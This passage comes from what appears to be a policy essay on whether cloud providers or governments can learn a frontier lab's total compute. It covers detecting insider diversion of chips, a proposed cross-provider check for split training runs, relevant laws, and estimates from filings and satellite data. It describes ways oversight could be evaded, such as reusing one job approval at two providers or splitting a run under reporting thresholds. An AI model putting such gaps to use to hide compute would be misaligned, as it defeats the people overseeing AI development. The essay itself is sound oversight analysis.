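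The overall figure does have a real advantage when the lab moves work between providers. If the lab shifts an approved 50,000-chip job from B to idle machines at A, the number of busy chips at A rises by an eighth of all the chips A supplies. A can't tell from its own records whether the job is new. Someone with the overall figure would see no change and could conclude that the job had only moved. Anthropic has software for moving work between providers, so jumps like this may be common enough at each of them to hide a 5% diversion.

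However, it helps only when the diversion adds to the lab's total use. If the 20,000 chips had been idle, using them would raise the number of operations. If the insider takes them from another project, unapproved work replaces approved work and the total may stay the same. The second case seems more likely at a lab that is short of compute, because it has few idle chips. Contracted and running capacity stay the same in both cases. Only the division of use is sure to change, and there the unapproved job could easily pass for research.

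### Why neither view shows whether a use was authorized

Even if A notices the 20,000 chips and correctly works out that they are training a model, it won't know whether the lab approved the job. According to Heim and colleagues, A would currently need direct access to the customer's code and data to learn much more than the job's type and size.

Even reading the code wouldn't show whether a job was authorized. Two researchers could run the same program on the same number of chips, one with permission and one without, and every measurement would be the same. The permission is recorded in an email or a budget system, if anyone wrote it down.

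The providers' combined records have the same gap. If the hypothetical lab divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2025, about 500,000 chips are doing R&D at any time. A job on 20,000 chips would use 4% of those, a plausible size for an experiment. The lab's own managers might be unsure about some jobs, since a team with a standing allocation of chips may start many that nobody approved individually.

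To find unauthorized use, someone would need a list of approved jobs to compare with the measurements. If the approved jobs added up to 980,000 chips and the providers found a million in use, 20,000 would be unaccounted for. The overall figure would then reveal the diversion, as stated in premise 5. But a single provider could make the same comparison if the list included where each job runs. A could compare its 400,000 busy chips with the 380,000 approved for use there and find the same gap without knowing anything about B, C or D.

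If the list of approved jobs doesn't say where each one runs, an insider could use one approval twice. After getting approval for a 20,000-chip experiment, the insider could run it at provider A and run an unapproved job of the same size at provider B. Each provider would find a job that matched the list, and only someone with both providers' records would notice the second job. The list also has to come from the lab, and an insider senior enough to approve jobs could add the unapproved one to it.

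## Combining the records of several providers

Premise 4 is that nobody combines different providers' records of a lab's compute. The providers could pool these records, or a government could collect them. Researchers have worked out how a joint check might operate, and several laws already require reporting that looks similar.

Heim and colleagues point out that combining records is much easier inside one company than across several, because a single provider already holds them all. Across companies, someone would have to match Anthropic's Amazon account with its Google account, convert measurements from different chips into a common unit, and persuade both companies to hand over data about one of their largest customers. Heim and colleagues worried that a customer might divide its work among providers to stay under a reporting threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic divided theirs for commercial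 reasons and announced it in press releases, but anyone who wanted their totals would still need the combined records.

### A proposal for a joint check

The most detailed plan comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Tim Fist also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Heim, and the plan builds on it. It makes five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten providers are able to run frontier training.
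2. Providers can record the key measurements of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs, and who ran them, to each other or to a central body.
5. A developer wants its new model within a reasonable time, which the plan puts at 18 months or less. A typical run takes about 100 days.

The second and third are close to true for frontier labs, since providers already collect most of the measurements and nobody rents 100,000 chips anonymously. The first is becoming doubtful, because the contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic alone involve about ten companies, though some of them may supply little more than buildings. Seferis and Fist say the exact number doesn't matter much. That seems right, because a regulator could handle fifteen reports as well as nine.

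The fourth assumption is the weak one. Seferis and Fist describe such reporting as "only partially implemented", which overstates how much of it happens. No US law requires it for American customers, and there is no public sign that the large cloud providers do it voluntarily.

If the assumptions held, the check would have two steps. In the first, each provider measures three things about every job: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the speed of the network between the machines. Network speed matters because chips that train one model together normally have to exchange results constantly. A job that exceeds the thresholds for all three counts as training. If it exceeds only one or two, it counts as potential training, and if it stays below all three, the provider can ignore it. A provider also counts a job as training if the customer says it is.

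Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which the 2023 US executive order required a report. They set it low so that the check would also catch pieces of a larger run. The low threshold will produce false alarms, but they accept this because few customers work at that scale and an unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with a missed training run.

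The second step adds up one customer's jobs across all providers. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. Suppose a lab's job at provider A uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations, its job at provider B uses 7 × 10²⁵, and a steady stream of data passes between them:

6 × 10²⁵ + 7 × 10²⁵ = 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations

Neither job reaches 10²⁶ alone, but together they do, so the regulator would inspect them.

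Seferis and Fist argue for the method case by case and did not try it on real data. They name one development that would defeat it, training with almost no communication between sites, because nothing would then link the jobs. The low-communication training methods tested so far still exchange data at regular intervals, a pattern Seferis and Fist expect providers to notice.

The check is meant to find developers that regulators don't know about. It would flag nearly everything that OpenAI or Anthropic runs. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical lab, 1,000 chips perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and a frontier lab runs many jobs larger than that. Serving customers would also count as potential training, because a large inference job exceeds at least the thresholds for operations and rate. The check would therefore be useless as an alarm, but a central body that received all the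 reports could add them up to get close to the lab's total compute use, a figure that, according to premise 4, nobody has.

Resale would complicate the total, because CoreWeave and Google could both report the same chips if OpenAI gets them from CoreWeave through Google. CoreWeave would list Google as the customer, and Google would list OpenAI. To avoid counting the chips twice, each provider would need to name the company that uses them, which the first supplier may not know for certain.

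### Why the rate of use helps

A provider that tracks only a running total of operations learns of a large training run late. A lab with 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, passes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 96 days, when the run may be almost over. The provider can see the rate, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, on the first day and use it to calculate when the customer could reach the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend recording both the total and the rate for this reason. The rate would also show that a customer is working at the pace of a reportable run, even if no single provider ever hosts enough of the run to reach the threshold.

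Developers can't avoid a high rate by being patient, because a slow run has a cost of its own. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a model which took years to train would be out of date when it was finished. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months. To reach 10²⁶ operations in that time, a lab needs:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

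That takes about 10,500 of the hypothetical lab's chips. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold even lower, so that a developer who stayed under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. A run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts three years needs about 2,600 chips.

Very few customers rent enough chips to trigger an inspection, so the threshold is a good way to identify the ones that matter. It doesn't help distinguish one frontier lab's activities from another's, or a normal month from an unusual one. Even the hypothetical lab's smallest supplier provides 100,000 chips, nearly forty times the threshold.

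### Would hiding a run take more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues gave a reason not to worry too much about developers splitting a training run among providers. Each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much training compute as the last, so if the reporting threshold sits just above the current generation, a developer would have to spread a next-generation run over more than ten providers to keep each part below it. They thought finding that many providers with enough capacity would be a "formidable challenge", and doing so unnoticed would be harder still.

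The arithmetic is right for a run ten times the size of the threshold:

number of providers needed ≈ size of the run ÷ threshold

However, the threshold is no longer just above the compute used for the current generation of models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and projected that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. An old threshold strengthens the argument for the very largest runs, because a lab would need about fifty providers to keep each one's share of a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations below the threshold. It offers little protection for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶, which could be split between two providers. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so a model trained with that much compute might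 also be more capable than earlier models trained with the same amount.

The supply of capable providers has changed more. A provider needs nearly 30,000 H100-class chips to host just under 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Those chips would draw about 34 megawatts, based on the average for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. TensorWave alone has agreed to supply OpenAI with more than thirteen times as much. Ten large enough providers may have been hard to find in 2024, but by the end of 2026 a shortage of suppliers is no longer the main obstacle.

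The remaining obstacle is technical, since training one large model across rival clouds is slow and awkward. Nobody has publicly done it at frontier scale. The legal benefit of dividing a run is also doubtful, because a threshold on training compute applies to the whole run wherever it takes place. Dividing the run makes a provider less likely to notice it but does not change the developer's duty to report it.

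The argument has little relevance to insiders. The diversion considered earlier, 20,000 chips for 30 days, comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the American threshold, so an insider could run all of it at one provider without triggering a report. Running copies of a finished model would not trigger a report at any scale, because the thresholds apply only to training.

### What the law requires

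The US came closest to combining providers' records with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), developers had to report training runs larger than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and disclose how they handled security and risk. Companies also had to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak speed. Cloud companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a frontier model.

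The US government could not have worked out a lab's total compute from these reports. Reports on training runs left out inference and every run below the threshold. Cluster reports covered the location and power of the machines, but not who was using them. The cloud companies' reports covered only foreign customers, which excluded American labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

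Two rules that would have put parts of the order into practice were still proposals at that point. The Commerce Department proposed the first in January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. According to Heim and colleagues, critics objected that it would burden privacy and American competitiveness. The second, proposed in September 2024, would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter.

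The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training a general-purpose model. Companies that offer a model above the threshold must put it through safety evaluations and adversarial testing, and must notify the European Commission that it has crossed the threshold. The Act calls these companies "providers", meaning providers of the model, so the duty falls on OpenAI and not on Microsoft, which rents computing power to it. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so a lab that trained one model at several clouds has to add up what it used at each. The Commission can therefore learn of a total across clouds, but only for a single model and only from the lab.

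California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million, according to Rahman. It also comes closer than the other laws to addressing the worry about insiders, because the largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law doesn't require developers to report how much compute that use takes. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

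The compute thresholds in these laws determine which models or developers the rules cover. So did the threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. The framework used 10²⁶ operations to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A legislator who wants to single out dangerous models doesn't need to know a lab's total compute, which is probably why none of these rules requires labs to report it.

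Congress has been slower than the states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals made by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would add government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

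Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on cloud companies in any of the three they compare. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe it the same way. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency "from frontier labs".

One power in the SAFE AI Act could change this. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require a company to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input to limit. To enforce a cap on it, a regulator would need to know how much compute the lab used for development across all its providers. Most of the act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

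Enforcing a new Californian proposal would depend even more directly on knowing a lab's total compute. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker have introduced a bill to limit the share of compute that the largest labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It would apply to five labs, which would file monthly safety reports for independent verifiers to check. Focal News is a small local outlet, and the details may change. If a lab used 300,000 chips for self-improvement, no cloud company could tell whether that was 30% of a million chips or 20% of 1.5 million.

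Under a federal bill backed by Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, every AI data center larger than 50 megawatts would have to file a yearly report on its environmental impact with the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). An analyst might learn something about a lab from a site where it is the only tenant, but the figures for a shared data center would combine all its customers.

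| Measure | Status | Who reports | About what | Does anyone receive a lab's total across providers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers, cluster owners and, for foreign customers, cloud companies | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations; large clusters | No |
| US customer-identification rule | Proposed January 2024 | Cloud companies | Foreign customers and their large training runs | No |
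| EU AI Act | In force | The lab | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Only for one model's training |
| California SB 53 | In force | The lab | Safety practices, incidents, risks of internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in 2027 | The lab | Safety protocols, incidents | No |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Federal bills | The lab and outside verifiers | Safety evaluations | No such duty described |
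| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | The lab and government evaluators | Safety, incidents, possibly limits on inputs | Might need one |
| Barragán and Beyer bill | Federal bill | Data centers above 50 MW | Environmental footprint | No |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | California bill | Five labs, with independent verifiers | Monthly safety reports; share of compute for self-improvement | Would need one |

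Premise 4 is therefore true of governments at the end of 2026. No law in the table gives anyone a figure for the total compute use of OpenAI or Anthropic, and the two proposals that might require one have not passed.

### A lab's own report and a provider's check

Labs themselves file the reports now required in the EU and California. This helps an insider senior enough to influence what the lab reports, since the same managers may approve the work and sign the form. Outside groups distrust self-reporting for more general reasons. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that the labs' transparency commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

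Most of the upcoming checks come from outsiders other than cloud companies. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organizations, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the labs. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These outsiders would mostly examine models and would depend on the lab for access.

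A cloud company's records can help verify a lab's reports because the lab didn't write them. Heim and colleagues noted that the 2023 order required developers to report their training compute without specifying how to verify it. They proposed that cloud companies also identify domestic customers working at frontier scale and keep records that the government could compare with the developers' reports.

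A company that hosted the whole training run could check the lab's reported total alone. If the lab reported 6 × 10²⁶ operations and the host had counted 9 × 10²⁶, the government would have a reason to ask questions. If three companies hosted the run, each could say only that its own part was smaller than the reported total, which would be true even if the lab had left out a third of the work. Checking even this one number therefore depends more on combined records as a lab spreads a model's training across more providers.

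Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company with close financial ties to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to go along with false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They give Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic as examples. They suggest more external scrutiny for such pairs, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps limits on the partnerships. Buying from many providers might help a little, since a lab would have to persuade several companies to misreport instead of one.

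A complete total would also have to include machines a lab runs for itself. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to in-house compute, so that a company can't escape them by calling its use internal. Covering in-house compute will matter more if Anthropic Direct grows as planned.

### Antitrust law, trade secrets and privacy

Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same customers. If they regularly told one another how much compute Anthropic was using and where, each could estimate how badly Anthropic needed more capacity and how much it would pay. Competition authorities tend to be suspicious of rivals who exchange such information, even for a good purpose. Heim and colleagues raise the antitrust problem but leave the detailed analysis to others.

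The simplest way to reduce the antitrust risk is for each cloud company to report to a government body instead of sharing information with the others. This is one of the two options in Seferis and Fist's fourth assumption. If Congress required the reports by law, it could also include an explicit antitrust exemption. Seferis and Fist suggest that the companies might start exchanging information voluntarily before any authority exists, but this would carry the greatest antitrust risk.

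Trade secrets are a problem even if the reports go to a government. Any competitor would value knowing how a lab divides its compute between research and customers, and when it starts a large training run. Anthropic has told investors that it worries about what its suppliers can learn. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with identifiers. This might be enough in most industries, but there are so few frontier labs that anyone in the business could guess which one was using a million chips. The providers would also have to use the same identifier for the same lab, so somebody would still need to keep a list of which identifier belongs to which lab.

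Heim and colleagues put more hope in technical methods for sharing only what is necessary. For a simple total, such methods are easy to describe. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many chips the hypothetical lab is using but has promised not to learn any single provider's figure. It picks a secret random number, say 812,000, and sends it to provider A. A adds its own 400,000 and passes the result, 1,212,000, to B. B adds 300,000, C adds 200,000 and D adds 100,000. D returns 1,812,000 to the regulator, which subtracts its secret number:

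1,812,000 − 812,000 = 1,000,000 chips

No provider learns another's figure from this, because each sees only a sum hidden by the random number. If A and C shared the sums they saw, they could work out B's figure, but better protocols prevent that. If a provider enters a false number, no protocol of this kind can detect it.

The total is the easiest figure to share privately, but it has limited use. Seferis and Fist's check needs data about each job, including when it ran, how fast, and how much data it exchanged with jobs elsewhere. Comparing the records with a lab's list of approved jobs would require the same detail. More detailed records are more useful for oversight, but they also reveal more about the lab's plans.

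Heim and colleagues also suggest limiting disclosure by having cloud companies report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This works when a customer does something plainly odd on one company's machines. But it can't produce a total of a lab's work across providers, because a company with a fifth of that work has no grounds for suspicion if its own fifth looks normal. The grounds would appear only in the combined records, and companies wouldn't report the data needed to combine them until they already had grounds for suspicion.

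Personal privacy is probably the smallest of the three obstacles. Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, mainly protects people, while a record that Anthropic used 200,000 chips in March is about a company. Heim and colleagues want to limit the scheme to the few corporations that work at frontier scale, which would exclude ordinary cloud customers. A scheme meant to catch insiders would be more intrusive because it would eventually have to identify the employee who started a job. The cloud companies would also need to state in their contracts what data they collect and who receives it.

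Combining records is harder when a lab uses data centers in several countries. Anthropic has contracted for capacity in Norway and plans inference in Asia, and a foreign government may not want companies on its territory reporting to the US government. European courts have struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the US. Heim and colleagues suggest that each cloud company report to the government of the country where the customer is based, which could then share information with its allies. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that would be the US government, wherever the machines were. Since January 2025, the US has had no rule that would require cloud companies to send such reports.

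## Other ways to learn a lab's total compute

Cloud companies don't pool their records of a lab's compute, and no government collects them. But many other people have tried to add up the parts, which casts doubt on premise 4, that nobody does so. Investors, lenders, chip makers and independent researchers all want to know how much compute a lab has, and some of them can find out without asking any provider. Their totals are usually in money or gigawatts.

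### What Anthropic had to publish

The fullest public record of a lab's compute is probably Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. It adds up the compute from Anthropic's suppliers, so an outsider doesn't have to link the company's Amazon and Google accounts.

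The amended filing contains two very different totals. One is what Anthropic has promised to pay, which as of November 10 was $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

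The other total is Anthropic's actual spending. Sean reports that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure was public 33 days after the quarter ended. Of the two totals, this one is much more useful for oversight because it covers every provider and a period that is already over.

It also gives each provider something to compare its own records with. If Amazon had billed Anthropic $2.5 billion for the quarter, it would know that it had about 25% of the business. Provider D, the hypothetical lab's smallest supplier, couldn't set an upper limit on the lab's total compute from its own records alone, but it could if it also had a published bill and a fair idea of what chips cost.

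*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes a weakness in the quarterly figures: auditors have checked only the years 2023 to 2025. You also can't tell from a bill how many operations the chips carried out, because Anthropic often pays for idle chips too.

The filing names many of the suppliers. Besides Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, they include two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Global Data Center Hub adds Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centers.

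Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic excluded an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion from its commitments total. These payments fall under agreements with no fixed value, because the sums depend on how much capacity arrives and when. But the total includes money that Anthropic may never spend. Of the $895.4 billion in the November 2 version, $213.8 billion was for agreements that carried termination rights or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or getting a permit.

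Even people who had read the October filing disagreed about the total. On the day it came out, Forlini put Anthropic's future compute spending at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn, writing for the same magazine, put its commitments at up to $750 billion. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had left the overall figure blank at that point, and the partial figures it gave overlapped, so readers couldn't simply add them.

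### OpenAI's figures come from other companies

OpenAI has no public filings of its own, so outsiders have to piece together its total compute from suppliers' filings, press releases, leaks and occasional court cases. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that he expected the company's compute bill to triple to $50 billion in 2026. That figure covers all its providers, but it is a single forecast with no breakdown.

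Suppliers' filings are an awkward way to learn a lab's total compute. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the accounting rule on disclosing major customers applies when one customer brings in 10% of a company's revenue for the year. A small neocloud can reach that level with a single contract from a lab, but Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, about $11 billion a year, are far below 10% of Amazon's revenue.

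Suppliers also report a backlog, the value of contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled. They can give it as one sum for all their customers, and Oracle's was $664 billion at the end of August 2026. Some deals are missing from the filings. CoreWeave announced its contract with Anthropic in a press release but didn't mention it in any of its filings with the US securities regulator, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

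With so little information, estimates for OpenAI depend heavily on method. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* calculated its total by multiplying more than 20 gigawatts of announced capacity by about $50 billion per gigawatt. Tunguz reached $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035, including $350 billion for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. The $350 billion comes from an industry benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt, not from a contract. OpenAI's own forecast is roughly $750 billion through 2030, up from $665 billion earlier in 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*.

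### Rebuilding the public ledger

A stricter approach counts only signed contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) does this and gets $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic.

The OpenAI figure is easy to check. Oracle accounts for $300 billion and Microsoft for $250 billion, both of which match OpenAI's announcements. AIStockWire gives Amazon $248 billion across the two labs, and subtracting Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion leaves $138 billion. That equals the $38 billion contract of November 2025 plus the $100 billion added in February 2026. CoreWeave and Cerebras, a chip maker that also rents out its machines, have $42.4 billion between them. CoreWeave's three contracts come to $22.4 billion, as Fierce Network's *Encyclopedia of AI deals* also finds, so Cerebras must have the other $20 billion:

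300 + 250 + 138 + 22.4 + 20 = $730.4 billion

For Anthropic, the best check is Kahn's figure of at least $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX together. The October filing put the minimum for Google at $114.5 billion, according to Rijo, and Anthropic raised it to $121.3 billion a week later. With the October figure, the four parts add up exactly:

114.5 + 110.0 + 44.9 + 120.5 = $389.9 billion

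Nscale's own registration statement puts its agreements with Anthropic at up to $44.6 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | OpenAI, $ billion | Share of $730.4 billion | Anthropic, $ billion | Share of $671.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 300.0 | 41% | None known | – |
| Microsoft | 250.0 | 34% | 44.9 | 7% |
| Amazon | 138.0 | 19% | 110.0 | 16% |
| Google | Not public | – | 121.3 | 18% |
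| SpaceX | None known | – | Up to 120.5 | 18% |
| Nscale | None known | – | Up to 44.6 | 7% |
| CoreWeave | 22.4 | 3% | 6.8 | 1% |
| Cerebras | 20.0 | 3% | None known | – |
| Remainder | 0 | – | 223.4 | 33% |

Anthropic's remainder is AIStockWire's total minus the amounts from the named suppliers. It presumably includes Lambda and some of the chips that Anthropic leases for its own data centers.

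The OpenAI column is incomplete because AIStockWire can't count contracts without a published price. OpenAI also rents from Google and TensorWave, and its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft was in addition to an earlier one of unknown size. Oracle's real share is therefore probably a little lower than 41%.

### Why contract dollars are not chips in use

Amazon has 16% of Anthropic's contract value, but two Amazon campuses supplied roughly half of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025. The contract shares in the table would therefore have badly understated how much of Anthropic's computing happened at Amazon, its most important supplier.

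Timing explains much of the difference. Oracle's $300 billion contract starts only in 2027, according to IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025), although Oracle already runs machines for OpenAI in Texas. The effect of timing is even clearer at Nscale, where only $2.6 billion of the company's $103.4 billion in contracts was active at the end of August 2026.

Some of the sums are also maximums, because AIStockWire counts "up to" amounts in full, including those for SpaceX. But either side can end SpaceX's first agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). At $1.25 billion a month, payments over the notice period come to about $3.75 billion, compared with a headline value of almost $45 billion. For Google, planned spending can be confused with the minimum. According to a press report quoted by Parekh, Anthropic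 planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years, 65% more than the minimum it later disclosed.

Cancellation terms are much clearer for Anthropic than for OpenAI. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can still leave the big cloud deals if the supplier commits a serious breach. The documents AIStockWire uses don't give cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts.

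Adding data center leases to cloud contracts could count the same machines twice, because a company that leases a data center often resells its capacity as cloud computing. AIStockWire therefore keeps $201 billion of data center leases in a separate table. Anthropic's $900.9 billion is much higher than AIStockWire's figure in large part because it includes leases, among them an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that hadn't started by September 30.

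Prices vary too much to simply convert a lab's spending into compute. In a later article, Cape Fear Advisors compared what buyers pay for one megawatt of capacity for one year. Microsoft pays about $9.7 million under a five-year contract, while CoreWeave charges around $40 million for commitments of three to six months. A billion dollars therefore buys 103 megawatts for a year at the first price and 25 at the second. Prices can differ even within a single supplier, as SpaceX gets about $5.27 per chip-hour from Anthropic and $11.46 from Google.

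Knowing the length of the contracts helps a lot. About $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.86 billion bill for the third quarter seems to have gone on short-term compute. Suppose that cost $40 million per megawatt-year and the remaining $4.86 billion bought capacity at the five-year prices Cape Fear Advisors found, $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Multiplying the quarter's spending by four to get a yearly rate gives:

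short-term: 4 × $5.0 billion ÷ $40 million ≈ 500 megawatts

long-term: 4 × $4.86 billion ÷ ($9.7 million to $18.7 million) ≈ 1,040 to 2,000 megawatts

On these assumptions, Anthropic had an average of 1.5 to 2.5 gigawatts running during the quarter. Without the split by contract length, the range would be 1 to 4 gigawatts. The estimate is crude because the prices come from other companies' contracts and the bill covers more than chips, but it uses only public documents.

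### Chip makers, investors, lenders and auditors

A chip maker knows how many chips it has shipped and to whom. But Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that rent them out, so it may not know who uses them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* describes a report that Nvidia told cloud companies to lease its chips only to customers it had approved. If the report is right, Nvidia would learn which lab holds each of those leases. It still wouldn't know Anthropic's total compute, because Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and AMD.

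Investors can get a total directly from the lab. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that OpenAI gave its investors its capacity for 2025 and a projection of 30 gigawatts by 2030. The 2024 documents behind Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research spending were also written for investors, who therefore knew roughly how OpenAI divided its compute before the public did. But a lab chooses what to include in such documents and writes them to raise money.

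Several of the labs' investors also provide their compute. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders overlap. An investor that is also a provider could combine what the lab tells it as a shareholder with what it measures on its own machines. Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, might in this way regain some of the view of OpenAI's total compute that it had as sole provider, unless confidentiality terms prevent it.

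Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they can't use those shares to choose directors. Google has a different kind of leverage. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. To check those targets, Google would need to see Anthropic's revenue, but not its compute use.

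Directors can learn more about a lab's total compute than shareholders can because they can ask managers for a breakdown by provider and purpose, though they would still rely on managers to prepare it. A majority of Anthropic's board seats are for directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Lenders usually see one part of the business in detail. Apollo and Blackstone arranged roughly $36 billion of debt to buy Google TPUs that Anthropic leases. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says the sites are reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The lenders would know about those chips but have no need to know about Anthropic's machines at Amazon. They may not watch Anthropic closely either, since Forkast reports that the senior debt relies on Broadcom's credit. Anthropic also has a general credit line, with $14.8 billion undrawn,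 and the banks behind it presumably get accounts for the whole company.

Auditors probably have the best independent view of a lab's spending. They can examine any contract or invoice and ask a provider to confirm it. However, they work for the lab, must keep what they learn confidential, and look for errors large enough to mislead investors. Using the 20,000 diverted chips for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, would cost $76 million at $5.27 per chip-hour. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's bill for one quarter. If Anthropic had already paid for the chips under a long contract, the diversion wouldn't change the bill at all.

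### Estimates from satellite images and permits

Researchers can estimate a data center's capacity without help from the lab or the provider. Satellite images show which buildings are finished and how much cooling equipment they have, and the cooling limits how much power the chips can use. Permits for generators and grid connections give a second estimate of the power. Dividing the estimated power by the typical power draw of a chip gives a rough number of chips.

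It is harder to tell who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind has between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide mainly because it isn't clear how Google divides its data centers among its own lab, cloud customers and other AI work. The same problem arises when OpenAI rents part of a Microsoft campus. Project Rainier's compute is easier to attribute because Anthropic is the only customer, or close to it. Spreading purchases over many shared sites therefore makes a lab's total compute harder to measure, both for outsiders and for its providers.

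These estimates also depend on what the labs disclose. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI start from the gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed. Epoch AI thinks those gigawatts refer to the peak power of the computing equipment alone, but it isn't sure. Like a satellite image, a power rating shows capacity, so it would be the same if half the chips were idle.

### People who can see inside the lab

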